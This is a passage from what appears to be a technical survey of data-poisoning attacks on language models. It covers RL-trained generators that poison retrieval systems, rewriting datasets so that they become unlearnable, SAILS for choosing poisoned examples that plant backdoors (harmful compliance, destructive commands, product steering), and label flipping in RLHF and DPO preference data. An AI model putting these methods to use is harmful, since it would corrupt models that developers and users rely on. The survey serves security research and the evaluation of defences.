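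In these main tests, the target's embedding model was one of the three that the attacker had used for the reward. Further tests suggest that this made little difference, since three retrieval systems unknown to the attacker also retrieved nearly all the texts. Success stayed between 86% and 92% when Hu and colleagues used other language models to write the answers, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After training on Harry Potter questions, the generator also succeeded on 78% of questions about news articles.

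With a different generation reward, the same method raised the share of negative answers to controversial questions from 6% to 60% on a system running Qwen3 8B, while two attacks designed to bias opinions reached at most 10%. Training used one sentiment classifier and evaluation used another, so the increase was not just a result of the generator exploiting weaknesses in the first classifier. A third version raised the rate of made-up answers from 6% to 98%. However, its reward required only that the answer overlap little with the correct one, which an irrelevant answer also satisfies, and the example in the paper is irrelevant to the question.

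Common defences helped only a little. Reordering the retrieved passages with a second model reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88% to 78%, and paraphrasing both the question and the passages reduced it to 73%. A perplexity filter would miss the poison, which had a perplexity of about 13, compared with 23 for the Harry Potter dataset. The poison's perplexity may be low because the texts are repetitive; the printed example states the false answer three times in slightly different words.

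Such repetition may be a weakness. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that poison containing the user's question is easy to filter because of traces in its wording and embedding. Confundo's reward for shared words encourages similar traces, and the three defences in its evaluation don't check for them.

Website owners can use the method against companies that copy their pages without permission. Hu and colleagues put generated text into the code of a fictitious academic's homepage and hid it from visitors. A retrieval system built on the page answered 40 questions about the academic correctly before the change and only 2 of them after it. They tested only one page, and a company that kept only the visible text would probably avoid the poison.

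### Making text useless for training

*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to protect datasets against unauthorised fine-tuning. The data owner rewrites a dataset before publishing it, so that people can still use it but models trained on it perform badly. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. This is data poisoning by the owner, and the victim is anyone who trains on the data without consent.

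The generator, based on Llama 3 8B, rewrites a batch of questions and leaves the answers unchanged. For each rewritten batch, the owner fine-tunes a copy of a proxy model on it and measures the copy's loss on clean questions. The reward is

r = L + λ₁ min(S − τ₁, 0) + λ₂ min(N − τ₂, 0).

L is the loss, S is the similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, and N is a measure of fluency based on perplexity. The last two terms are zero when S and N are above the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and negative below them. This is the same bilevel problem as in gradient attacks, except that a measured result replaces the outer gradient.

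Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 8B before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on either the original or the rewritten data.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
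| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |

Average accuracy was 17.7 points lower with the rewritten data than with the original, while no earlier method lowered it by more than 2.7 points. The effect varied widely by subject. On science and medicine, the rewritten data made the model much worse than it had been before fine-tuning. On MATH, an unauthorised trainer would still gain 13.8 of the 17.8 points that the original data provides.

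How well the protection works also depends on the model being trained. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score by 29 points but Qwen3 14B's by only 11. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 74.2% to 59.7%, but adding five random tokens to the end of each question lowered it further, to 51.2%. The effect was weaker with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

Mixing in clean data did not help the unauthorised trainer much. When only 20% of the training examples were rewritten and the rest came from a similar clean dataset, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was still only 40.8%. Three people and three language models rated samples of the rewritten text almost as highly as the originals for fluency and usefulness. In one mathematics problem, the only visible change was an added phrase hinting at a step in the solution.

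### One reward per training run

Confundo can calculate a reward in one round of retrieval and answering, but an attacker who poisons training data has to train and test a model to measure the effect on the finished model. Muhamed and colleagues used such runs as the reward for reinforcement learning and needed about 6,500 of them on a small model. Each run took them 40 minutes with an 8-billion-parameter model, so the same number of runs at that size would occupy one graphics processor for six months.

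TextCloak avoids this by making only one LoRA update to the proxy for each reward, then testing the proxy on at most eight clean examples. Training the generator took between 1.5 and 20 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset. However, the reward measures the effect of a single step, whereas an unauthorised trainer takes many. Wallace and colleagues' attack on review classifiers has the same limitation.

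In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) get more information from each run by giving every example its own reward. This reward is the derivative of the final result with respect to the example's weight wᵢ in the training loss. A single reward for the whole dataset doesn't show which examples helped, and they estimate that learning from it could take thousands of times more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the per-example rewards lead to nearly the same generator update as the single reward.

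In one of their experiments, a Llama 3.2 model learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases wrote a scannable QR code into a small patch of GPT-2's weights. Each update of the generator used 98,304 paraphrases, and one GPT-2 training run supplied a reward for each. In a smaller version with a simpler image, the paraphrases still looked like ordinary rewritten articles. Only rewards computed through all 96 training steps reproduced that image perfectly, which suggests that TextCloak's use of only one step may also weaken it.

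Thrush and colleagues compute these rewards as metagradients, using Engstrom and colleagues' method. The attacker therefore again needs a differentiable training process and the memory it requires, and loses the main advantage of the score-function approach.

### Rewards that are mostly zero

With a yes-or-no reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every text fails. If each text succeeds independently with probability p, all K texts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1% and K = 8, this is 92%, so GRPO learns from only about 8% of groups.

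Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *RIPRAG*, an earlier attack on retrieval systems in which the attacker could plant documents, ask questions and observe whether the answer changed. They added a second reward for documents that contained the target answer and shared words with the question, which gave the generator something to learn from before any attack succeeded. They also compared each document with the whole batch instead of only with others for the same question, so that one success on any question makes the advantages differ from zero.

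On one set of questions, the full method succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 9% without the word-overlap reward and 17% with ordinary GRPO. Without the reward for actual success, it still reached 48%, so a simple rule about which words to include accounted for much of its success. Training involved planting a document and asking a question hundreds to thousands of times, which the system's operator might notice.

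Another remedy is to start with a better generator. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes an attack on the memory that personal AI agents keep between conversations. The attacker first searches for fairly successful texts, fine-tunes the generator on them, and then starts reinforcement learning. An extra term in the objective rewards uncertainty about the next token, so that the generator keeps trying new wordings.

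### Loss of variety

A generator that finds one successful text may produce little else, which makes the poison easier to filter. A reward computed for each text separately, like an influence score, also doesn't account for overlap between texts, so the poison set as a whole may be weak.

In theory the KL penalty prevents this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option with a positive starting probability still has a positive probability at the optimum, since an exponential is never zero. But that probability can be too small to matter. In the table of three texts, the first two have a combined probability of about 0.25% when β is 0.05.

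*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising the average reward, which always favours the highest-scoring outcome, so the penalty can only counteract this preference and needs careful tuning. But with yes-or-no rewards, the ideal distribution multiplies the probability of every successful text by the same factor, which preserves their variety. A real generator can't match that distribution exactly, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then favours narrow generators.

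For example, suppose generator A writes varied texts that succeed 95% of the time, at a divergence of 1 from the starting model. Generator B repeats one text that succeeds 99% of the time, at a divergence of 10. With β = 0.01, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.89. With β = 0.001, A scores 0.949 and B scores 0.98, so training favours B.

Attackers have a reason to accept this risk, because leaving out the KL penalty can raise the success rate. Lv and colleagues left it out, and adding a reference model back reduced their success rate from 72% to 50%. These rates don't measure how much variety the generator lost without the penalty.

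### Gaming a substitute reward

When the true reward takes too much compute to calculate, the attacker uses a substitute, and the generator may find texts that score well on it without having the intended effect. Thrush and colleagues tried to train a generator to write paraphrases that would improve a model's predictions in another language, without telling the generator which language. With rewards based on embedding similarity, spelling similarity or a language classifier, the generator rarely wrote in the right language, and when it did, it repeated a few words over and over.

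Confundo's results depend on combining rewards that limit one another. When Hu and colleagues trained the generator with only one embedding model, the poison worked mainly on systems that used the same one. When they removed the generation reward, the success rate on Llama 3 8B fell to 6%, and the retrieval rate fell to 5% even though they kept the retrieval reward. The texts became more fluent, so the generator may have learned to satisfy the fluency reward at the expense of the others.

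When Zhao and colleagues rewarded TextCloak's generator only for the damage measured after one training step, the rewritten questions had almost no connection with the originals (average similarity 0.12). Yet a model fine-tuned on them scored 89.6% on ARC-Challenge, close to the 91.9% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The generator had probably learned to disrupt a single update in a way that further training overcame.

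A generator rewarded only for preserving meaning still lowered accuracy to 66.7%, about half of the full method's effect in the same comparison. Much of the protection on this dataset therefore did not come from the measured damage.

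## Learning to predict which set of poisoned examples works best

Muhamed and colleagues trained a small language model to predict how well a whole set of poisoned examples will work, rather than scoring each example separately, and used its predictions to search for effective sets. Their method, SAILS, normally writes no new text, unlike Confundo and TextCloak. The trigger, the target answer and the number of poisoned examples stay fixed, and the attacker chooses only which existing requests to turn into poisoned examples.

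### How much the choice matters

The main experiments use LoRA to plant three backdoors in Llama 3 8B. When the trigger appears, the first should make the model refuse a harmless request, the second should make it answer a harmless request with a destructive computer command, and the third should make it agree to a harmful request. For the third backdoor, a sentence of agreement counts as success, even if no useful harmful advice follows.

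In the small version of these experiments, the attacker adds four, five or two poisoned examples to 100 or 200 clean ones. In the full-scale version, the attacker adds nine, nine or five, in the same order, to roughly 1,000 clean ones. The candidate poisoned examples come from pools of 800 or 900 requests.

Attack success varied from 3% to 80% when only the choice of examples changed, and most choices worked poorly. In the small refusal experiment, 82% of randomly chosen sets never produced the behaviour. The average success rate was 4%, but the best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%. Results were similar for a backdoor in a shopping agent, where 750 random pairs of poisoned examples had a median success rate of 0%, a mean of 8.5% and a maximum of 84%.

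Testing every set is infeasible even in the small experiments. Choosing four examples from 900 gives 27 billion possible sets, and at three minutes to train and test on each set, one graphics processor would need about 155,000 years.

### Why individual scores do not add up

Muhamed and colleagues studied how examples work together by building a set for the small refusal backdoor one example at a time. At each step they tried every remaining candidate in a separate run and kept the best. Attack success was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example gave 0%.

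The jump from 0% to 76% could partly come from how success was counted. The model always wrote its most probable answer, so it refused only once a refusal became more probable than the normal answer, and a steady rise in the refusal's probability would look like a sudden jump. But this threshold can't explain why the four examples that did best individually gave 49% when used together, 27 points less than the set built step by step. If individual effects added up before reaching the threshold, those four would have been the best possible set.

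Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that ranking examples by their individual effects can pick the wrong set, even in linear regression and even when those effects are exact. They studied which examples to remove from the training data. For example, a model that is the mean of four points at 0, 0, 10 and 10 has a value of 5. Removing one of the 10s lowers it by 1.67, so adding the two individual effects gives a predicted drop of 3.33 for removing both, but the true drop is 5. They call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first.

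Adding examples to the same model creates the reverse problem. If the data start as two points at 0, adding a point at 10 raises the mean by 3.33, but adding a second point at 10 raises it by only another 1.67. An attacker who adds up individual effects would therefore overestimate the combined effect of near-copies.

Influence functions can include a correction for this overlap. Let uᵢ be H⁻¹ times the training gradient of example i, and u the sum of the uᵢ over the set. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate that adding the set to N training examples changes the target loss f by

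−(1/N) ∇f · u + (1/2N²) uᵀ H_f u,

where H_f is the Hessian of f. The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second contains a product for every pair of examples. It is positive when two examples shift the model in similar directions, which makes the predicted benefit of having both smaller.

Heo and colleagues used the estimate to choose helpful training data, picking 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for Llama 3.1 8B. Random selection gave an average score of 63.0 across seven benchmarks. Selection with ordinary influence scores, which ignore overlap between examples, averaged only 57.3, while selection with the pair term averaged 66.9. However, their method requires the model's gradients and an approximation of its curvature, which an outside attacker may not have.

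The value of a poisoned example can also depend on how many others are in the training data. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes finding strong poisoned examples by recording how often a model forgets each one during training. When the training data included more poisoned examples, the model learned the trigger so easily that differences between the examples no longer showed.

### The SAILS loop

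SAILS predicts how well a set of poisoned examples will work from the text of the examples. Its scorer is DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, which takes as input the joined text of all the poisoned examples in the set. It can therefore score examples that have never appeared in a run, and it needs no access to the victim's weights. Estimating the effect of every example and every pair directly from test results would require fitting 405,451 numbers for a pool of 900 candidates, using a few thousand runs at most.

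The scorer predicts the victim's average loss on the target answer when the trigger is present, and a lower loss means a stronger attack. Success rates would make poor training data because most random sets score exactly 0%, while the loss still shows how close each set came to succeeding.

The attacker first fine-tunes and tests the victim on several hundred random sets, usually 500, and trains the scorer on the results. The search then repeats four steps:

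1. Propose a large number of candidate sets, by default 500,000 random ones.
2. Score all of them, which takes about five minutes.
3. Test a shortlist of about ten with real train-and-test runs. Most of these are the highest-scoring sets, and a few are random.
4. Retrain the scorer on all the results so far.

After using up the allotted runs, the attacker picks the set that did best when tested, which may not be the set with the best predicted score.

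Retraining matters because the search relies on the scorer's predictions for very unusual sets. The top ten of 500,000 sets are the top 0.002%, and 500 random sets have only about a 1% chance of including even one from that group. At first, the scorer's training data therefore contains almost no evidence about the sets it ranks highest. Testing the shortlisted sets and retraining on the results adds that evidence. With the same number of runs, this improved attack success by about three to eight percentage points over training the scorer on random sets only.

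It is less clear how much the scorer gains from modelling interactions. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a linear regression on the average hidden representation of the examples in a set. For sets of equal size, this regression just adds up one contribution per example, so it can't represent redundancy between examples. Yet it ranked sets slightly better than DistilBERT in the refusal and command settings, and only somewhat worse in the compliance setting. Much of SAILS's advantage over influence scores therefore seems to come from learning from measured results, which also corrects errors in the scores of individual examples.

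### What a shortlist can miss

The scorer doesn't have to identify the best set, as long as it puts a good one on the shortlist. Let R(S) be the true strength of set S and R̂(S) its predicted strength. Let B be the best proposed set and O the best set on the shortlist. Muhamed and colleagues prove that

R(B) − R(O) ≤ max(0, R(B) − R̂(B)) + min max(0, R̂(S) − R(S)),

where the minimum is over the sets S on the shortlist. The first term is the amount by which the scorer underestimates B. The second is the smallest overestimate on the shortlist.

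The proof has two cases. If B is on the shortlist, the attacker loses no attack strength. If it isn't, every shortlisted set S has a predicted strength at least as high as B's. B's true strength therefore exceeds that of S by at most the amount B was underestimated plus the amount S was overestimated. This holds for every shortlisted set, so the attacker can use the one with the smallest overestimate.

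Suppose B would succeed 80% of the time but the scorer predicts 60%, and three other sets fill the shortlist.

| Shortlisted set | Predicted success | True success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 2 | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

The bound is 20 + 4 = 24 points. After testing all three, the attacker keeps set 2 and loses 14 points compared with B. An attacker who trusted the highest prediction would have used set 1 and lost 40 points.

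The theorem assumes that a run measures a set's strength exactly and that the shortlist contains the highest-scoring sets. Adding random sets to the shortlist does no harm, but the bound then uses only the overestimates of the top-scoring sets. The bound also compares the result only with sets that the attacker proposed. In the small refusal experiment, the attacker's 500,000 proposals cover about one in 54,000 possible sets, and there may be stronger sets among those it did not propose.

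### Results with equal numbers of runs

The fairest comparison gives SAILS, random search and the best influence method 1,500 runs each. The influence method ranks sets by combining TRAK with the similarity of hidden representations, and the attacker tests the top 1,500. The table shows attack success on new inputs in the small experiments.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
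| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Best influence method | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Influence scores helped with refusal but did worse than random search in the other two settings, so on average they were no better than random search. Muhamed and colleagues' headline figure is an improvement of 30 percentage points over influence methods, but those methods had only ten runs each. With the same number of runs for each method, the improvement is 21 points.

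The 77% also slightly overstates how well SAILS works, because it uses the best version of SAILS in each setting. One version tests the highest-scoring of many random sets, as described above. Another repeatedly swaps single examples to improve the predicted score. Based on their separate results, using either version throughout would have averaged 72% or 73%, still well above 56%.

Doubling the number of runs to 3,000 raised SAILS's average to 81%. Building sets one example at a time with real runs reached 78% but took 1,600 to 4,500 runs per setting. In all these tests, the models showed the target behaviour on fewer than 5% of inputs without the trigger.

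### Compared with reinforcement learning

Muhamed and colleagues also compared SAILS with their generator that used train-and-test runs as its reward. The victim was SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, trained on two poisoned examples among 20 clean ones. Each run took about a minute. In the best of several training configurations, the generator, trained with GRPO, reached 74% after about 6,500 runs.

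SAILS reached a 68% success rate with about 370 runs according to the main results, but about 1,068 according to an appendix. The saving is therefore either 18-fold or sixfold. Random search levelled off at about 44%, and TRAK reached 54% with 1,500 runs.

SAILS has no advantage with very few runs, because the scorer needs results to learn from. Testing just the ten sets that TRAK ranked highest already gave 36%.

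### Small experiments, large models and other victims

The attacker can train the scorer on small runs, which take about three minutes on Llama 3 8B, compared with 40 for a full-scale run. Muhamed and colleagues trained it on about 1,500 small runs, used it to rank sets of poisoned examples for full-scale training, and tested only about ten of those sets at full scale. The attack success rate was 80% for refusal, 69% for command and 58% for compliance.

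About 120 full-scale tests of random sets would take the same computing time, and the best of those reached 58%, 49% and 48%. The scorer was trained on sets of two to five examples, but its rankings were still useful for sets of five to nine. The advantage over influence scores varied. TRAK with a penalty for similar examples reached 76% for refusal, close to SAILS, but only 49% for command.

Searching on one model and attacking another worked less well. Muhamed and colleagues trained nine other models on each of ten sets they had selected for Llama 3 8B and ten random sets. The best selected set produced a lower loss on the target answer than the best random set in 16 of 27 comparisons, often by a small margin. An attacker who can't run tests on the victim model may therefore gain little from the search.

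A fine-tuning service can provide those tests. Muhamed and colleagues used one to attack Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. They added two poisoned examples to 200 clean ones and allowed 200 runs for the search. Random pairs succeeded 16% of the time on average, and the best of 200 reached 46%, while SAILS reached 72%. The SAILS figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from ten final candidates, chosen on the same test inputs used to report it. Results also varied by about seven points between training runs.

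SAILS also worked in two experiments on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. A backdoor that inserts a malicious instruction into generated computer commands succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 47% for random search, which also used 1,200 runs. The shopping agent bought the attacker's chosen product in 91% of tests, compared with 84% for the best of 750 random pairs. That experiment updated all the model's weights, so the method isn't limited to LoRA.

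### When a higher score means a weaker attack

Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool for SmolLM from 900 candidates to 50,000. This should help the attacker, since the larger pool contains every set available in the smaller one and more. The highest TRAK scores rose, but the best of TRAK's ten top-ranked sets succeeded 16% of the time, down from 36%. With SAILS, the success rate rose from 60% to 68%.

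This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimises it. It also happens with the reward models used in alignment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score a model achieved at a given distance from its starting point.

Chance errors explain part of the effect. Suppose each score equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest error is typically about 32 points among 900 candidates and 42 among 50,000, so the top score rises even if the new candidates are no better. But these errors alone would not normally make the selected sets worse. Redundancy may explain the fall, because a larger pool contains more near-copies of the highest-scoring example, and choosing examples by an additive score selects them together.

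TRAK's scores were also unreliable for individual examples. They correlated with the measured effect of each example at 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance. For compliance, examples with higher scores therefore tended to be slightly weaker.

Muhamed and colleagues then edited the words of one poisoned example to raise its TRAK score, which roughly doubled in all three settings. Attack success rose from 38% to 69% in the refusal setting but stayed between 9% and 13% in the other two. The edited text often became meaningless.

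A learned scorer has the same weakness if the attacker optimises for its score too hard. On SmolLM, a generator trained to maximise a fixed scorer's score reached only 28% success. Retraining the scorer every few steps raised this to 56%, still below SAILS. Swapping examples to improve the predicted score sometimes reduced actual success to single digits. Testing the shortlist with real runs reduces this problem, since the attacker can discard sets that the scorer overrated.

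### Clean data and training noise

The experiments use only two to 12 poisoned examples. For the three main backdoors, Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest number that sometimes worked, because selection can make a difference at that size. With 50 or 90 examples, as in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks, a random set may already succeed most of the time, so selection has less room to improve the attack.

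The search also assumes that the attacker can reproduce the victim's training, because each test run uses the victim's model, clean data and training procedure. In the main experiments, every weight update uses all the training examples, so that repeating a run gives the same result. Developers normally train on small random batches. With random batches, the sets chosen by SAILS still did better on average than those chosen by influence scores, but success varied considerably from run to run.

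When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data but kept the same poison, the attack's success rate fell to 0% under the repeatable procedure. With random batches, the same data gave success rates of up to 71% in individual runs. A developer who tested the extra clean data as a defence only once, under the repeatable procedure, would wrongly conclude that it had removed the threat.

*Homeopathic Learning* found that more clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe one of its experiments in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. The poisoned examples showed cheating on a grading program and shared an unusual system prompt. Under that prompt, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 16% once clean examples made up 80% of the data.

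The learning rate also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares 36 pairs of models trained on the same poisoned data, where the models in each pair differ only in learning rate. All 16 successful attacks occurred at the higher rate. A set of poisoned examples that SAILS finds under one training procedure may therefore fail under another.

### Testing a defence against selected poison

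In the small refusal experiment, a developer who tested a defence that did nothing against five random sets would have had a 37% chance of seeing no successful attack. The developer might then credit the defence, when the attacks had failed because of the choice of examples. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have had a similar problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 of them with stronger attacks and broke them all.

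Anyone reporting that a defence works should therefore say how the attacker chose the poison and how many runs the search used. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a stronger test, a 1,500-run search on the small experiments, takes about 76 hours on one graphics processor and costs $75 to $150. Even without a scorer, testing many random sets and reporting the best one is much more informative than reporting the average.

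Muhamed and colleagues did not test SAILS against filters or other active defences, so its success rates apply only to undefended models. The search rewards only attack success, so a strong set might be easy to detect. To test whether the attack can evade a defence, a developer would have to run the search with that defence active, so that a set scores well only if it gets past the defence and still changes the model.

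## Poisoning preference data and reward models

An annotator can poison a model without writing any of its training text, by marking the worse of two answers as better. How much this changes the model depends on how the developer uses the comparisons to train it.

### From comparisons to behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, in which the probability that people prefer y to another answer z is

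P(y over z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training fits the scores that make the labels in the dataset most probable. Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B, and nine prefer A. The best fit gives a gap between the two scores where σ(gap) = 0.9, so the gap is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If one of the nine flips their label, the gap falls to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With 90 votes out of 100 for A, one flip would lower the gap only from 2.20 to 2.09.

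Most preference datasets have one label per pair of answers. But the reward model computes its scores from embeddings, so pairs whose answers differ in similar ways act like repeated votes on one comparison. A flipped label can therefore change the scores of answers to other prompts.

The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a precursor of GRPO, and a KL penalty of strength β. As with a generator of poison, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.5, a reward gap of 2.20 makes A 81 times as likely as B, and a gap of 1.39 makes it 16 times as likely. The one flipped label therefore raises B's share from 1.2% to 5.9%.

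Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the separate reward model with the language model's implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio of its probabilities to those of the reference model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal language model to find r(x, y) gives this implicit reward plus a term that is the same for both answers to a prompt, so the term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly to fit the labels. In the ideal case, DPO and training with a separate reward model produce the same language model, and a flipped label does the same damage.

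### Choosing which labels to flip

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model write longer answers, which cost more for users who pay by the token. Their method, RankPoison, selects which preference pairs to flip. It first keeps only pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, since flipping these rewards length. It then drops pairs whose two answers get very different scores from a clean reward model. Flipping a pair with a score gap of d raises the training loss by d, because ln(1 + eᵈ) − ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) = d, so flips with small gaps interfere least with the safety training. From the remaining pairs, it flips those with the largest difference in length.

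The table compares RankPoison with random label flips. Both attacks flipped 5% of the labels, all from pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

| | Average answer length | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 74 tokens | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 tokens | 73.1% | 9.9% |

Two models whose answers are typically the same length would each write the longer answer about half the time, so random flips had only a small effect by this measure. RankPoison lengthened answers more often than random flips did and damaged safety less, which makes it harder to notice. In a backdoor version, the trigger was an ordinary word at the start of a question. When the trigger was present, 70% of answers were longer than the clean model's, compared with 54% for other questions.

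Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues chose the opposite kind of pair in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, revised from a 2024 version). They wanted DPO to train a model to give harmful answers after a trigger. They trained a clean DPO model, used its probabilities to calculate the implied reward gap between the answers in each pair, and flipped the pairs with the largest gaps. This attack had to reverse the safety training that RankPoison had to leave intact, and pairs with one clearly safer answer probably teach that reversal best. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's answers after five passes through the data.

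| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs, about 212 pairs selected by score, was as effective as poisoning 4% chosen at random. Narrowing the selection further with gradients often made the attack weaker than using the simpler score alone. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data, and flipping a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%.

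The attacker needs a good proxy model, however, because the highest-scoring pairs vary between models. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either.

### Whether DPO is easier to poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO because their attack needed to poison only 0.5% of the data, while earlier research had needed 4% or more to plant a backdoor through a reward model and PPO. But their attack also needed about 4% when it flipped pairs at random, so the difference comes from choosing which pairs to flip. In the earlier PPO experiments, choosing pairs with a large reward gap had not helped. DPO may therefore be more vulnerable than PPO to an attacker who chooses pairs carefully, but about equally vulnerable to one who flips them at random, though the two studies measured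 success differently.

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many pairs an attacker must add to produce a chosen policy (a set of answer probabilities for all prompts). They assumed that rewards and log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. The further the chosen policy is from the starting model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the starting model compared with RLHF. DPO may therefore be harder to attack than RLHF when the attacker wants a drastic change.

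Their bounds also depend on the size of the clean dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of examples to plant a backdoor. The results are compatible because many clean pairs counteract a change in a model's general behaviour, but few contain the trigger and so could counteract a backdoor.

### The cheapest set of label changes

RankPoison picks pairs by a rule of thumb. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change to the labels that yields a given policy. Since the rewards determine the policy, the attacker needs labels that yield a given reward model.

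Suppose the reward is w · φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed embedding with n entries and training adjusts only the weights w. For pair i, let dᵢ be the embedding of the first answer minus that of the second, and let θᵢ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The derivative of the training loss is zero when

Σ θᵢdᵢ = Σ σ(w · dᵢ)dᵢ.

The labels appear only in the sum on the left, which has n entries. Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model.

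Let θ_O be the original labels, θ_A the labels after an existing attack such as RankPoison, and ζ the changes the attacker will make instead. With the dᵢ as the columns of a matrix Φ, the attacker's problem is

minimise ‖ζ‖, subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1.

The constraints are linear and the cost is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum and standard software can solve the problem. By the theorem, solving it is equivalent to finding the lowest-cost attack. The solution produces the same reward model as the original attack at the same or lower cost.

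For example, suppose the embedding has one entry, four pairs have differences 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the annotators always preferred the first answer. An attacker who flips the first three labels lowers the sum from 6 to 3. Flipping only the fourth label also lowers it to 3. Either way, the fitted weight is 0 and the reward model gives all answers the same reward, but the second attack needs one flip instead of three.

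Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the total change to the labels. Let u be the projection of θ_A − θ_O onto the row space of Φ, which is the part that affects the reward. The total change is at least ‖u‖² divided by the largest absolute value among u's entries. In the example, u is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.75) and the bound is 0.75 / 0.75 = 1, so no attack can succeed with less total change than the single flip. The attacker can reduce the total change most when the pairs greatly outnumber the embedding's entries, because there are many label changes to choose from and few conditions to meet.

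The problem is convex only because θᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1. With one annotator per pair, a label is either flipped or not, so the attacker has to round θᵢ to 0 or 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, allowed only whole flips and studied DPO on models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. If m is the reward gap that the model implies for a pair, the correct label pulls the model towards the better answer with strength 1 − σ(m), and the flipped label pulls it towards the worse one with strength σ(m). Both strengths are 0.5 when m is 0, and they are about 0.05 and 0.95 when m is 3. Because the pulls are in opposite directions, their strengths always add up to 1 and the features are fixed, flipping a given pair's label shifts the gradient by the same vector at every point in training.

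The attacker must then find flips whose shifts cancel the clean data's gradient at the target policy. Each shift is at most 2β long, so a gradient of length 10 with β = 0.1 requires at least 50 flips. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. For other kinds of model, the shift changes during training.

Defenders can use the constant shift too, because its length is the same whichever answer is labeled as preferred. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai compute the shift for every pair before training, then remove the pairs with the largest shifts or give them less weight. This biases the result because it also discards clean information.

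### When the embeddings move

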